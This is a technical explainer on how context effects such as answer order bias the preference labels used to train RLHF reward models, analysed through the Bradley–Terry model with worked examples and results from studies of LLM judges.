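# When context effects in preference labels become noise and when they bias the learned reward

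## How comparisons become a reward, and where context enters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, especially language models, on judgments about which of two outputs is better. It suits goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as helpfulness, but that people recognize when they compare two attempts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons between answers and use them to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and one answer and outputs a numerical score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

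The judgments in the middle step depend partly on context, which can include the order of the two answers or the length of the other answer. The reward model doesn't receive this context when it scores an answer. Some of these influences only make the judgments less decisive. Others bias the scores the reward model learns to give, and developers then train the language model toward those biases.

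### Judging a pair

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of assistants that store facts about their users, used a typical judging task. Participants saw a query with Response A and Response B side by side and chose among five options, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Most developers keep only the direction of the preference, not its strength, so each comparison becomes one label showing which answer won. The judge can also be a language model. Lambert reprints a well-known prompt for this purpose, which places one answer below the other and tells the model to avoid position bias and ignore length. These instructions suggest that both position and length can affect judgments.

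People do not always judge the same pair of responses the same way twice. Ten participants in the memory study judged the same pairs again three days later, with their earlier choices hidden, and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. Ignoring ties, this is the rate we would expect if every pair had a favorite that people chose 80% of the time, independently on each occasion (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). The result is consistent with moderate preferences and a good deal of randomness, but it comes from very few people, and we can't tell whether their choices changed by chance or because something about the situation had changed.

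### The Bradley–Terry model

To turn such labels into scores, developers need a rule that links scores to chances of winning. The usual one goes back to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry on ranking things from paired comparisons. Each answer i has a score r_i, and a judge prefers i to j with probability

P(i beats j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The logistic function σ converts any number into a probability. Its argument is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of i's chance of winning to j's. Δ denotes the score gap r_i − r_j. A gap of 0 means an even contest, a gap of 1 means i wins 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means 88%.

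The formula uses only the gap between the two answers' scores. Adding the same constant, such as 10, to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no predicted probability, so no number of comparisons can determine that constant. Because judges normally compare answers to the same prompt, the constant can also differ between prompts. If an answer to one question scores 3 and an answer to another scores 1, that is therefore no evidence that the first answer is better.

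Maximum likelihood training minimizes the sum of −log σ(r_winner − r_loser) over all labels, where σ(r_winner − r_loser) is the model's probability of the observed result. Each label pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down in proportion to the probability the model gave the opposite result, so an upset changes the scores more than an expected win does. Over many judgments of one pair, the pushes balance when the predicted win rate equals the observed one. If i wins 73 times in 100, the fitted score gap is log(73/27), which is about 1.

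Reward modeling data rarely includes 100 judgments of one pair. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) contrast reward modeling with language model leaderboards, where each model takes part in thousands of matches, while a given answer usually takes part in only one. One match is too few to estimate a separate score for each answer, so the reward model is a regression that predicts scores from features of the text. If a feature tends to go with winning, for whatever reason, the model also applies that feature's score to answers no judge compared.

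### Temperature, and what the scores are for

The formula treats choices as partly random, and Sun and colleagues give one account of where the randomness could come from. Suppose each judge compares the true values of the two answers after adding a personal bias to each, and picks the larger. If the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution across judges, the Bradley–Terry formula comes out exactly. If the biases are τ times as widely spread, it becomes

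P(i beats j) = σ(Δ/τ).

As the temperature τ rises from near zero, the better answer's win rate falls from nearly 100% toward 50%. Win rates depend only on the ratio Δ/τ, so a gap of 2 at temperature 2 gives the same 73% win rate as a gap of 1 at temperature 1. Standard training sets the temperature to 1 whatever its true value τ, so it fits a true gap of Δ as Δ/τ. The flattening factor κ is the ratio of the fitted gap to the true gap, which here is 1/τ.

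A weak preference in the data is therefore ambiguous. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the answers are close in value from those that are hard because a large difference is difficult to notice, such as a subtle error in a fluent text. Both produce splits near 50–50, so the Bradley–Terry fit assigns a small gap to both.

How much this hurts depends on how the fitted reward model is used. In reinforcement learning, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the optimizer makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving far from the base policy (the model's distribution over answers before this step). A simpler procedure, best-of-N, draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Sun and colleagues stress that only the order of the scores matters for finding the best answer.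 With a penalty, the scale matters too, but shrinking every gap between scores by the same factor only has the effect of strengthening the penalty. An error that changes which answers score higher is more harmful because it moves the optimizer toward the wrong answers.

### Adding context to the model

Let c stand for the context of a judgment, meaning how the pair was shown and beside what. A context effect is the change it makes to the log-odds, written δ_ij(c):

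log-odds that i beats j in context c = Δ_ij + δ_ij(c).

The training data contain the answers and the winner, without c. What developers fit the reward model to is the pooled preference probability

p_ij = the average over c of σ(Δ_ij + δ_ij(c)).

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study a broader version of this problem that they call hidden context, which also covers differences between annotators and between the criteria they apply. Not all such variation is error. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, grant that someone who picks answer A in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference, which is worth learning if the variation comes from weighing legitimate considerations. They distinguish this from variation that depends on surface wording or presentation order, which a reward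 model should not learn.

They also give some reason to doubt that inconsistency cancels out. In their analysis of two feedback datasets, removing the most inconsistent annotators moved mean ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale and, for 18.6% of prompts, flipped the majority verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. If those annotators' ratings had only scattered around the same center as everyone else's, the means should have moved much less. This evidence isn't conclusive, because inconsistent annotators may also hold different views, and they were rating single items rather than comparing them.

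So the thing to find out about any context effect, pair by pair, is whether δ is symmetric around zero or favors one answer on average. Symmetric means that an effect of +d is exactly as common as an effect of −d, for every size d. If it is, the better answer remains the more likely winner. The proof takes two lines. Let i be the better answer, so that Δ > 0, and match each context with effect d to one with effect −d:

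σ(Δ + d) + σ(Δ − d) > σ(Δ + d) + σ(−Δ − d) = 1.

The inequality holds because Δ − d is larger than −Δ − d, and the equality holds because σ(x) + σ(−x) = 1. The probabilities in the two matched contexts therefore average above one half, and so p_ij is also above one half.

Suppose the gap between two answers is 1, and the context adds 2 to it in half of the judgments and subtracts 2 in the other half. The better answer wins 95% of the time in the favorable context and 27% in the unfavorable one, or 61% overall, compared with 73% without the context effect. An effect like this is noise, because it leaves the better answer of every pair the more likely winner and only brings the odds closer to even. Now suppose the context subtracts 2 in three quarters of the judgments and does nothing in the rest. The better answer then wins only 38% of the time. A shift can reverse the likely winner in this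 way because, averaged over contexts, it favors answers with some feature and so changes their learned score. Collecting more labels would only measure the 38% more precisely.

Requiring only that δ average to zero, rather than that it be symmetric, is not enough. Suppose the true gap is 0.5, and the context adds 9 in one judgment out of ten and subtracts 1 in the other nine. These effects average to zero, yet the better answer wins only 44% of the time. The large boost can raise the win probability to at most 100% in one judgment, while the small penalty lowers it in the other nine. For context effects to cancel on average, the changes they cause in win probability must average to zero.

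Context effects don't have to be symmetric to act as noise, either. Xing models the log-odds of a judgment as the true gap Δ times an attention multiplier, plus a default term for things like order and salience. A multiplier of one half with no default term is equivalent to a context effect of δ = −Δ/2, or a temperature of 2. This effect shifts the log-odds of every judgment toward the worse answer, but the better answer still wins more often than not.

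The simplest shift occurs when the default is a property of each answer. Suppose each answer i has a bonus s_i unrelated to its quality, so that δ_ij = s_i − s_j in every context. Xing's examples are systematic preferences for familiar formats or for concise answers. The Bradley–Terry model then fits the data perfectly with r_i + s_i in place of r_i, so a good fit does not show that the learned reward reflects quality. The model ranks a pair wrongly whenever the worse answer's advantage in bonus exceeds the better answer's advantage in quality.

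### What the fit recovers when the model is false

In general, the pooled probabilities do not follow the Bradley–Terry formula, even if the probabilities within every context do, because an average of logistic curves is not a logistic curve. Training still produces scores, and two theorems describe them.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved the more general result in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, showing that the fit is the Bradley–Terry model closest to the data in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL divergence measures how badly one set of probabilities predicts outcomes that follow another, and it is zero only when the two agree. The argument groups all labels for one pair together. Their loss splits into a part that depends only on how evenly judges were divided, which the choice of scores cannot change, and the KL divergence between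 the pooled preference probability and the model's prediction. The fit therefore minimizes the average KL divergence over pairs, weighted by how often judges compared each pair.

The fit recovers the pooled probabilities exactly if they have the Bradley–Terry form, and otherwise gives the nearest probabilities that do. Pukdee and colleagues simulated both cases with 16 items, set up so that the nearest Bradley–Terry model had the same scores in each. With up to 131,072 comparisons, the fitted scores approached these scores in both cases. The average error in the predicted pair probabilities fell to 2.8 percentage points when the true probabilities had the Bradley–Terry form, but remained at 6.6 when they didn't.

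Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when judges compare all pairs equally often, the fit ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that orders candidates by their average probability of beating the others. This follows from the balance of pushes described above. At the best fit, an answer's predicted wins, summed over all its opponents, equal its actual wins. Since predicted wins rise with the score, the answer with more total wins gets the higher score, even if the model mispredicts individual pairs.

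Their own example shows what can go wrong with three answers, a, b and c. Judges prefer a to b 60% of the time, a to c 60% of the time, and b to c 90% of the time. By majority, a beats both rivals. But its average win rate is 60%, while b's is 65% (the mean of 40% and 90%) and c's is 25%. So b gets the highest score. Solving for the fit with c's score set at zero gives 1.03 for a and 1.17 for b, and these predictions:

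| Pair | Judges' choices | Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 60% | 46% |
| a over c | 60% | 74% |
| b over c | 90% | 76% |

The fitted scores give each answer the right total (46 + 74 = 60 + 60 for a) but miss every pair by about 14 points. No scores could match all three pairs. In log-odds, a leads b by 0.4 and b leads c by 2.2, so a would have to lead c by 2.6 and win 93% of those comparisons, rather than the observed 60%.

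The weights also affect the ranking. If judges compared a with b more than one and a half times as often as each of the other pairs, the fit would rank a first, even though nobody's preferences had changed.

These win rates can come from a symmetric context effect. Let the true gaps be those above, 0.4 between a and b and 2.2 between b and c, so that a truly leads c by 2.6. Suppose that only the comparisons of a with c take place in contexts that shift the gap, adding or subtracting about 4 equally often. The win rate of a over c then drops from 93% to 60%. In each pair δ is symmetric and the better answer still has the majority, yet the fitted ranking is wrong. Xing constructs a nearly identical case from unequal attention. All three majorities are correct, but judges notice the difference between the two weaker answers far more easily than the other two differences, and the second-best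 answer gets the top score.

Noise within each pair is thus harmless to the ranking only if it flattens the pairs similarly. This is guaranteed if δ has the same symmetric distribution for every pair. The pooled probability is then the same increasing function of the score gap for every pair, so the better of two answers also does better against any third, and the Borda count ranks them correctly. Siththaranjan and colleagues similarly prove that if hidden context adds an independent random amount to each answer's value, drawn from the same distribution for all answers, then under a mild condition on that distribution the learned order matches the order of the answers' average values.

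Xing tested whether log-odds add up across pairs, as the Bradley–Terry form requires, on 15,001 votes between 32 language models from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on answers from competing models. The votes failed the test at the 1% level, but the best-fitting scores lost only 0.0034 bits of information per comparison. This small misfit does not bound the error for single answers, because each contestant was a whole model and the votes pooled many prompts and voters. The test also would not detect a bonus that belongs to the answers, since such a bonus adds up across pairs just as quality does.

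## A judge that favors the first answer, with the order randomized

Many judges that compare two answers favor one position. The order bias, b, is the log-odds an answer gains from coming first, so b is positive if the judge favors the first answer and negative if it favors the second. Developers can't easily train this bias out of a judge, so they usually randomize the order or show every pair both ways. Order then adds b to the better answer's log-odds in half of the judgments and subtracts b in the other half. This symmetric effect is noise, and it moves the odds toward even by an amount that depends on the size of b and on how position enters the judgment.

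### How large the preference is

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI AI Bias*, asked language models to choose between two descriptions of the same product, one written by a person and one by a language model. The models saw each pair in both orders, so a model that ignored position would have chosen the first description half of the time on average. GPT-4 chose it in 59 of 79 valid choices (74.68%, with a margin of error of about ten points either way), and Llama-3-70B chose it in 83.07% of 880. (The paper's text once attributes the Llama figure to "Mistral-70b", but its table lists it under Llama.) The preference for the first option weakened or reversed with abstracts of scientific papers. Llama-3-70B chose the first abstract 62.96% of the time, and the smaller Llama-3-8B, which had favored the first product description, chose the first abstract only 16.92% of the time.

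Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, re-examined the records of a later version of this experiment, which added film summaries. Across the 27 runs with position data, the share of choices that went to the first text ranged from 10.9% to 92.3%. In the median run, the model picked the same position in both orders for 40% of the items, so order decided those choices. Even on the same test on the same day, GPT-3.5 chose the first film summary 11% of the time in one run and 49% in another.

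Newer judges tend to have less order bias, though some still have a lot. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models as judges on MT-Bench, a benchmark of 2,391 comparisons, showing each pair in both orders. It reports how far the share of verdicts for the first answer was from 50%, but not in which direction. Claude Opus 4.6 was off by 0.4 percentage points, the median judge by 4.5, GPT-5.4 by 8.3 and the small Qwen 3 8B by 19.2. Asking a judge the same question again does not reveal this bias. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was off by 12.5 points, had two of the strongest order biases, yet both reproduced their verdicts almost perfectly when asked again.

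The overall share of first choices can also understate the effect of order. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve judges, including GPT-5, pairs of answers in seven languages. The judges chose the first position in both orders for 15.0% of comparisons and the second position in both orders for 4.2%. Order therefore decided almost a fifth of the comparisons, but the overall share of first choices would be only about 5 points above 50%, because the two biases partly cancel.

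Estimates of a judge's order bias vary with the task, so a single figure means little without it. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the first answer won most of GPT-4o-mini's judgments on 21 of 29 questions. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found the model only 4.7 points from even. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) compared summaries in both orders and found that it favored the second answer. The paper estimated order bias in log-odds, and on the scale of b its estimates are about −1.1 for GPT-4o-mini, −4.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and −0.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Yet Norman and colleagues found Claude Haiku 4.5 only 4.1 points from even on MT-Bench.

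When a model's weights are public, researchers can read the log-odds directly instead of estimating them from choices. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, did this for seven such models choosing between two investment portfolios. Six favored the first option, and the estimates of b ranged from −0.57 for Gemma 4 31B to +1.38 for Qwen 3 14B. Telling a model to explain its reasoning before choosing increased the bias in all four models they tested this way. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, it grew from 0.17 to 2.63, and in Qwen 3 8B it also changed direction, from +0.31 to −1.14. Choosing a portfolio is not the same as judging an answer, so these numbers are better evidence of how position affects a choice than of how biased a typical judge is.

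The evidence on people is thinner. Mikhailov and colleagues' human annotators preferred the answer in slot A in 58% to 64% of non-tied judgments on every criterion except safety. This could be order bias, or the better answers may have landed in slot A more often. Only judging the same pairs with the slots swapped would settle it. If order explained the whole excess and the answers were otherwise evenly matched, b would be between 0.3 and 0.6.

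### How much the score gap shrinks

Suppose for now that b is the same for every pair. If both orders are equally common, the pooled preference probability is

p = ½[σ(Δ + b) + σ(Δ − b)].

The Bradley–Terry fit to a single pair is the log-odds of p, which works out to

fitted gap = Δ − ln[(1 + e^Δ cosh b) / (e^Δ + cosh b)], where cosh b = (e^b + e^(−b))/2.

The sign of b makes no difference, so a judge who favors the second answer flattens the scores exactly as much as one who favors the first.

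For two answers of similar quality the formula simplifies. At any point x the logistic curve has slope σ(x)(1 − σ(x)), and it is steepest at x = 0, where the slope is ¼. Order bias moves the judge away from this steep part, to +b in one order and −b in the other, and the slope is the same at both points. A small difference in quality therefore moves the win rate by σ(b)(1 − σ(b)) per unit of score instead of by ¼. Dividing one slope by the other gives the flattening factor near a tie:

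κ = 4σ(b)(1 − σ(b)).

A judge with bias b = ln 3, or about 1.10, splits two equal answers 75 to 25 in favor of one position, so κ = 4 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.75. This bias is close to the size Zhang and colleagues estimated for GPT-4o-mini. If the true gap is 1, the better answer wins 89% of the time from the favored position and 48% from the other. The average is 68%, compared with 73% for an unbiased judge, and the fitted gap is 0.77.

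Order bias shrinks larger gaps by a smaller fraction. When one answer is much better, the worse one rarely wins, and order bias multiplies its odds of winning by e^b in one order and by e^(−b) in the other. The average multiplier is cosh b, so the fitted gap is smaller than the true one by ln cosh b, which is 0.51 for b = ln 3. A true gap of 4 then gives a fitted gap of 3.51, which is 88% of the true gap. For a tiny gap, the figure is 75%. Randomized order bias therefore differs from a higher temperature, which would shrink every gap by the same factor.

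### A judge who sometimes goes by position alone

Position could also enter in a cruder way. Suppose that on a share λ of trials the judge picks the first answer without weighing the contents, and otherwise judges fairly. With the order randomized, each answer wins half of the position-only trials, so

p = (1 − λ)σ(Δ) + λ/2.

Even an answer that is vastly better can't win more than 1 − λ/2 of the time. Near a tie κ is 1 − λ, so λ = 0.25 flattens close pairs as much as b = ln 3 does. At larger gaps the two judges have very little in common:

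| True gap | Fitted gap at temperature 4/3 | Fitted gap with order bias ln 3 | Fitted gap with position alone in 25% of trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.61 | 1.30 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 3.51 | 1.83 |
| 8 | 6.00 | 7.49 | 1.94 |

In the last column no fitted gap can exceed ln 7, or 1.95, the log-odds of an 87.5% win rate.

Laurito and colleagues warned that this kind of order bias could hide a model's real preference. In their example, a model takes the first item 80% of the time, and in the other 20% it chooses the text written by a language model 90% of the time. With the order randomized, the observed preference is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50% = 58%. The order bias has shrunk the preference from 2.20 to 0.32 in log-odds.

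In this example, position alone decides 80% of trials. The model would choose the first item in 90% of all trials, because it would also choose it in half of the rest. If the model instead chooses the first item in 80% of all trials, λ is 0.6 and the 90% preference is measured as 66%. But if the judge has an order bias in the log-odds and picks the first of two equal answers 80% of the time (b = ln 4), the same preference is measured as 83%. Developers therefore can't tell from the rate of first choices alone how much of the preference they are missing.

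Buchanan and Foster's results support the log-odds version, at least for their models. On easy pairs, where one portfolio was better in both return and risk, order decided none of 1,260 comparisons. It decided 14% when the choice traded return against risk, and 42% when the model found the two portfolios about equally attractive. A judge that sometimes ignored the contents would do so on the easy pairs too. The log-odds on those pairs, corrected for position, averaged 6.1. That is a win rate above 99%, too high for a cap like the one in the table.

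The difference matters most for judges with a mild bias. If a judge is d away from an even split between equal answers, κ near a tie is 1 − 4d² when the bias acts on the log-odds, and 1 − 2d when the judge goes by position alone. The first formula has d squared because small losses in one order nearly cancel the gains in the other. Applied to the rates that Norman and colleagues measured, the formulas give:

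| Judge | Distance from 50% first choices | κ if bias acts on the log-odds | κ if position alone sometimes decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.4 points | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o (the median judge) | 4.5 points | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3 points | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.5 points | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 19.2 points | 0.85 | 0.62 |

The third column is optimistic because the measured rates include pairs with a clear winner, where order bias in the log-odds has little effect on which answer the judge picks. The split between equally good answers would be more lopsided.

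Both formulas assume that a judge's verdicts vary from trial to trial. Norman and colleagues ran their judges at temperature 0, where a language model always gives its most likely verdict. Such a judge picks the better answer in both orders if Δ is larger than b, and picks whichever answer comes first if Δ is smaller. Close pairs then come out as exact draws and all other pairs as unanimous wins. The better answer still never loses the majority, but the labels don't show which answer in a close pair is better, and collecting more labels from the same judge won't change that.

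### What flattening costs

If a judge's verdicts vary, more labels help. Near a tie, the better answer's win rate exceeds 50% by about κΔ/4, while the random variation in the observed rate after n labels is about 1/(2√n). To detect this lead as confidently as with an unbiased judge, developers need 1/κ² times as many labels, which is 1.8 times as many for κ = 0.75 and 25 times as many for κ = 0.2, the value in Laurito and colleagues' example. For a gap of 0.2, the expected lead reaches twice the standard error after about 400 labels from an unbiased judge, or about 710 from a judge with b = ln 3 (κ = 0.75). Showing each pair equally often in both orders, instead of drawing the order at random each time, reduces the factor for this judge from 1.8 to 1.3, because chance imbalances in the order no longer add to the variation.

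The second problem arises because order bias shrinks small gaps proportionally more than large ones, and more labels don't solve it. Suppose answer X is truly 4.0 above a reference answer, but judges never compare the two directly. Instead, a chain of four comparisons links them, each between answers 1 apart. Another answer, Y, is truly 3.9 above the reference, and judges compare those two directly. With b = ln 3, each gap of 1 shrinks to 0.768, so the fit puts X at 3.07. Y's gap of 3.9 shrinks to 3.41, so Y gets the higher score although X is better. The comparisons form no loops, so Bradley–Terry scores can match every fitted gap exactly, and there is no misfit to detect in the data. Any answer between about 3.55 and 4.0 above the reference would also be wrongly scored above X if judges compared it directly with the reference.

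If the judge had gone by position alone in a quarter of the trials, the error would be in the opposite direction and larger. An answer 4 above the reference, compared with it directly, would get a learned reward of 1.83, while an answer only 3 above it, compared through a chain of three steps of 1, would get 2.17. A higher temperature never causes such reversals, because it shrinks the rewards from chains and from single comparisons by the same factor.

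This is consistent with the result that symmetric noise preserves the ranking, because that result requires judges to compare all pairs equally often. Preference datasets are rarely so balanced. They can mix pairs of similar answers from one model with pairs that compare a strong model's answer to a weak model's, and a reward model links these comparisons through the features the answers share. It is unclear how often this reverses a ranking in real data. With the log-odds version of the bias, reversals occur only between answers whose scores were already fairly close.

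### One-sided errors and random swapping

A judge who favors the first answer mostly errs when the second answer is better. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* that such one-sided errors need not bias the reward. In their setup, each record consists of a first answer, a second answer and a label, which is +1 if the first answer won and −1 if the second did. Let π be the share of records in which the first answer is truly preferred, e₁ the chance of a wrong label in those records, and e₂ the chance of a wrong label in the others.

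The proof uses the fact that the training loss depends only on the label multiplied by the score gap between the first and second answers. If someone swaps the two answers in a record and flips the label, both factors change sign and the product stays the same. Swapping any set of records therefore leaves the loss unchanged for every possible reward model. Now swap each record with probability one half. The first answer is then truly preferred in half of the records, and the chance of a wrong label is the same in both directions, namely

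πe₁ + (1 − π)e₂.

The swapped and original data have the same loss, so one-sided errors affect training in the same way as symmetric errors at the same average rate. In the paper's illustration, π is 0.8, so the first answer is better in 800 of 1,000 records. Those 800 are all labeled correctly, but half of the other 200 are labeled wrong. After the swap, the first answer is better in 500 records and the second in the other 500. Each group has 50 wrong labels, an error rate of 10%.

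The position-only judge fits this scheme. If the order is random, π is one half. The judge never errs when the first answer is better and errs with probability λ when the second is, so its average error rate is λ/2. Flipping a fair judge's verdicts at that rate gives the formula for p above. Nishimori and colleagues require e₁ and e₂ each to be below one half, which excludes Laurito and colleagues' example with λ = 0.8. But the swapping argument doesn't depend on this limit. The average error rate in the example is 0.4, so the better answer still wins most comparisons.

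The proof also assumes that the error rate doesn't depend on what the answers contain. Order bias in the log-odds breaks this assumption. With b = ln 3, it has the same effect as flipping a fair judge's verdict 12.5% of the time when the answers are equal, 10% when the gap is 1 and 1% when the gap is 4. The errors remain noise because the better answer still wins most of the time in every pair, but the fitted gaps no longer follow the constant-rate formula. Nishimori and colleagues list the constant-rate assumption as a limitation of their analysis, noting that annotators are more likely to mislabel similar answers than distinct ones.

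Other violations are harmful. The paper's example of one-sided errors is an annotator who always prefers answers from GPT-4 to those from GPT-3.5, whatever their quality. This annotator has error rates of 0 and 1, and the second lies outside the range the proof allows. The larger problem is that the errors depend on which model wrote the answer. Suppose GPT-4's answer is better in 80 of 100 pairs. The annotator is wrong in all of the other 20, always in GPT-4's favor, but the formula gives an average error rate of 20%, which looks mild. Swapping the records changes which answer is listed first, but not which model wrote it. The reward model therefore learns to score the marks of GPT-4's style above any quality difference in the data, which shifts the learned reward rather than adding noise.

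The same thing happens when the order is not random. Swapping the stored records afterward can't change which answer the judge saw first. Suppose two answers are equally good, the judge has b = ln 3, and one of the answers comes first 70% of the time. That answer wins 0.7 × 75% + 0.3 × 25% = 60% of the comparisons, so the fit gives it a lead of 0.41. It would still win half its comparisons against an answer that is better by 0.51, which an unbiased judge would prefer 62.5% of the time. If the favored position usually goes to answers from one particular model, as it might when a script always lists the newest model first, the reward model will learn to score that model's style higher. Test sets can have the same defect. Norman and colleagues note that RewardBench, a common benchmark for reward models, stores the correct answer of every pair in the first position, so they randomized the positions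 before giving the pairs to their judges. Without this step, a judge with b = ln 3 would score 75% on pairs it could not tell apart.

### Training on randomly corrupted labels

Noise without a direction can leave a reward model well above chance even when it affects most of the labels. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people graded how much better one answer was than another on a seven-level scale, and replaced a share of the grades with random ones. A random grade favors either answer equally often, so the corruption resembles a position-only judge with randomized order, where λ is the share of grades replaced. The model trained on clean labels picked the better answer in 84.3% of RewardBench pairs on average. Accuracy fell to 80.4% with 25% of the grades replaced, 75.7% with 50% and 72.2% with 75%.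 It came close to chance, at 53.2%, only when every grade was random.

Small differences between these figures may not mean much. In a second test, moving grades up or down by one level, which usually leaves the same answer ahead, gave accuracies between 80.8% and 84.6%, with no trend as the share of altered grades grew. The four-point drop at 25% random grades is about as large as this variation, and the same corruption made almost no difference on RM-Bench, a second benchmark (65.5% against 65.4%). At 50% and above, accuracy fell on both benchmarks.

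Nishimori and colleagues found a much steeper decline in a simpler setting. They trained a small network on 10,000 comparisons to score pictures of handwritten digits, with larger digits having higher true scores, and flipped each label with a fixed probability. With the standard logistic loss, the network scored the larger digit higher in 89.8% of test pairs with no labels flipped, 73.9% with 20% flipped, and 58.3% with 40% flipped. With the ramp loss, the share fell less, from 92.2% to 86.8% and 70.8%.

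Under the logistic loss, a label that contradicts a confident prediction pulls on the scores more strongly than any other label, and when many labels are wrong, much of this pull is in the wrong direction. The ramp loss is flat once the score gap exceeds 1 in either direction, so a label that contradicts a confident prediction has no pull. The ramp loss is a symmetric loss, meaning that ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is constant, and random flips provably do not change which reward function minimizes such a loss. However, symmetric losses recover only the order of the scores, not the size of the gaps.

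The paper also reports fine-tuning a language model with 3 billion parameters on 20,000 preference pairs, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the language model from the labels without a separate reward model. On Anthropic's dataset of conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness, the DPO model's answers beat reference answers 84.5% of the time with the original labels and 79.6% with 40% of the labels flipped. On UltraFeedback, another preference dataset, the rate fell from 60.3% to 55.5%. With a symmetric loss in place of DPO's logistic one, the rates at 40% flips were 82.1% and 60.7%. Flipping 40% of labels leaves κ at 0.2 near a tie, so a loss of about five points is small. The language model probably lost less accuracy than the digit network because it already had useful features and went through the data only once, while the digit network started from scratch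 and could memorize wrong labels over 100 passes. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, so the win rates may also contain some order bias.

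## A first-answer preference that depends on the answers

The calculations so far gave each judge the same order bias b for every pair. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) found that b can change in size and direction with the quality of the options. They asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B to choose the best color for a child's room, or the strongest résumé for one of four professions. The options came in four quality tiers. Each model saw every pair in both orders and every set of three in all six orders, at sampling temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. The temperature divides the model's log-odds before it picks an answer, so its choices are deterministic at 0 and follow its own probabilities at 1.

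The options in a pair always came from the same tier. For the colors, the researchers chose pairs in which neither color won consistently. These are the percentages of choices that went to the first option at temperature 1, including a repeat of the color test on the newer Claude 4 Sonnet:

| Model and task | Best tier | Second tier | Third tier | Worst tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, colors | 98 | 89 | 31 | 21 |
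| Claude 3 Haiku, colors | 73 | 15 | 20 | 15 |
| Llama 3 8B, colors | 72 | 86 | 60 | 16 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, colors | 91 | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, résumés | 100 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, résumés | 63 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B, résumés | 82 | 83 | 8 | 0 |

Every model favored the first of two excellent options and the second of two poor ones, but the tier at which the preference switched varied by model. With three poor options, the models usually favored the middle or last one. For GPT-4o-mini's color choices, b fell from about +3.9 in the best tier to −1.3 in the worst.

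This may help explain why GPT-4o-mini favored the first answer in *The Coin Flip Judge?* but the second when Zhang and colleagues had it compare summaries, though the two studies differ in much more than the quality of the texts. It is also unclear whether people switch in the same way. In an experiment in Carney and Banaji's *First Is Best* (2012), people leaned toward the first option even when it was a criminal.

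### Preferences that order can hide

At temperature 0, the models in the study by Yin and colleagues chose the same position in both orders 98% of the time. To test whether the models were indifferent between the options, the researchers ran each comparison 600 times at temperature 1, half in each order. In eight of the twelve color pairs (one per tier for each of the three original models), one color won significantly more often than the other. Five of these preferences were slight, between 54% and 56%, and the other three were between 61% and 65%. Five of the twelve résumé pairs also had a significant favorite. The paper's text mentions a résumé that a model chose 1.5 times as often as its rival, but the widest split in its tables is 66 to 34, or nearly two to one.

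Yin and colleagues use these tests to sort preferences into three kinds. A preference is robust if the model chooses the same option in both orders at temperature 0. It is fragile if the model chooses by position at temperature 0 but favors one option at a higher temperature. The model is indifferent if it favors neither option at any temperature. In terms of scores, a preference is robust when the gap Δ is larger than the order bias, fragile when it is smaller but not zero, and absent when Δ is zero.

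Their example of a fragile preference has two options worth 5 and 5.1 to the model. Suppose the first position adds 1. The model then compares 6.1 with 5 when the better option comes first, and 5.1 with 6 when it comes second. At temperature 0 the first option wins both times, so 1,000 comparisons with balanced orders split exactly 500 to 500. They would split the same way if the options were worth 5 and 5.9, or if the two values were swapped. Since all these cases produce identical labels, collecting more comparisons would not reveal which option the model values more.

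Sampling at temperature 1 restores the better option's lead. That option wins 75.0% of the time when it comes first and 28.9% when it comes second, or 52.0% overall, compared with 52.5% under an unbiased judge. The lead needs about 2,000 balanced labels to reach twice its standard error, compared with 1,600 from an unbiased judge. The same method can estimate one of the hidden preferences in the study. Claude 3 Haiku chose Pale Linen over Oyster 64% of the time and the second position about 80% of the time. If both rates hold for the same comparisons, it chose Pale Linen 94% of the time in second position and 34% in first. This implies a true gap of about 1.0 and an order bias of −1.7, while a Bradley–Terry fit to the pooled choices would give a gap of only 0.58.

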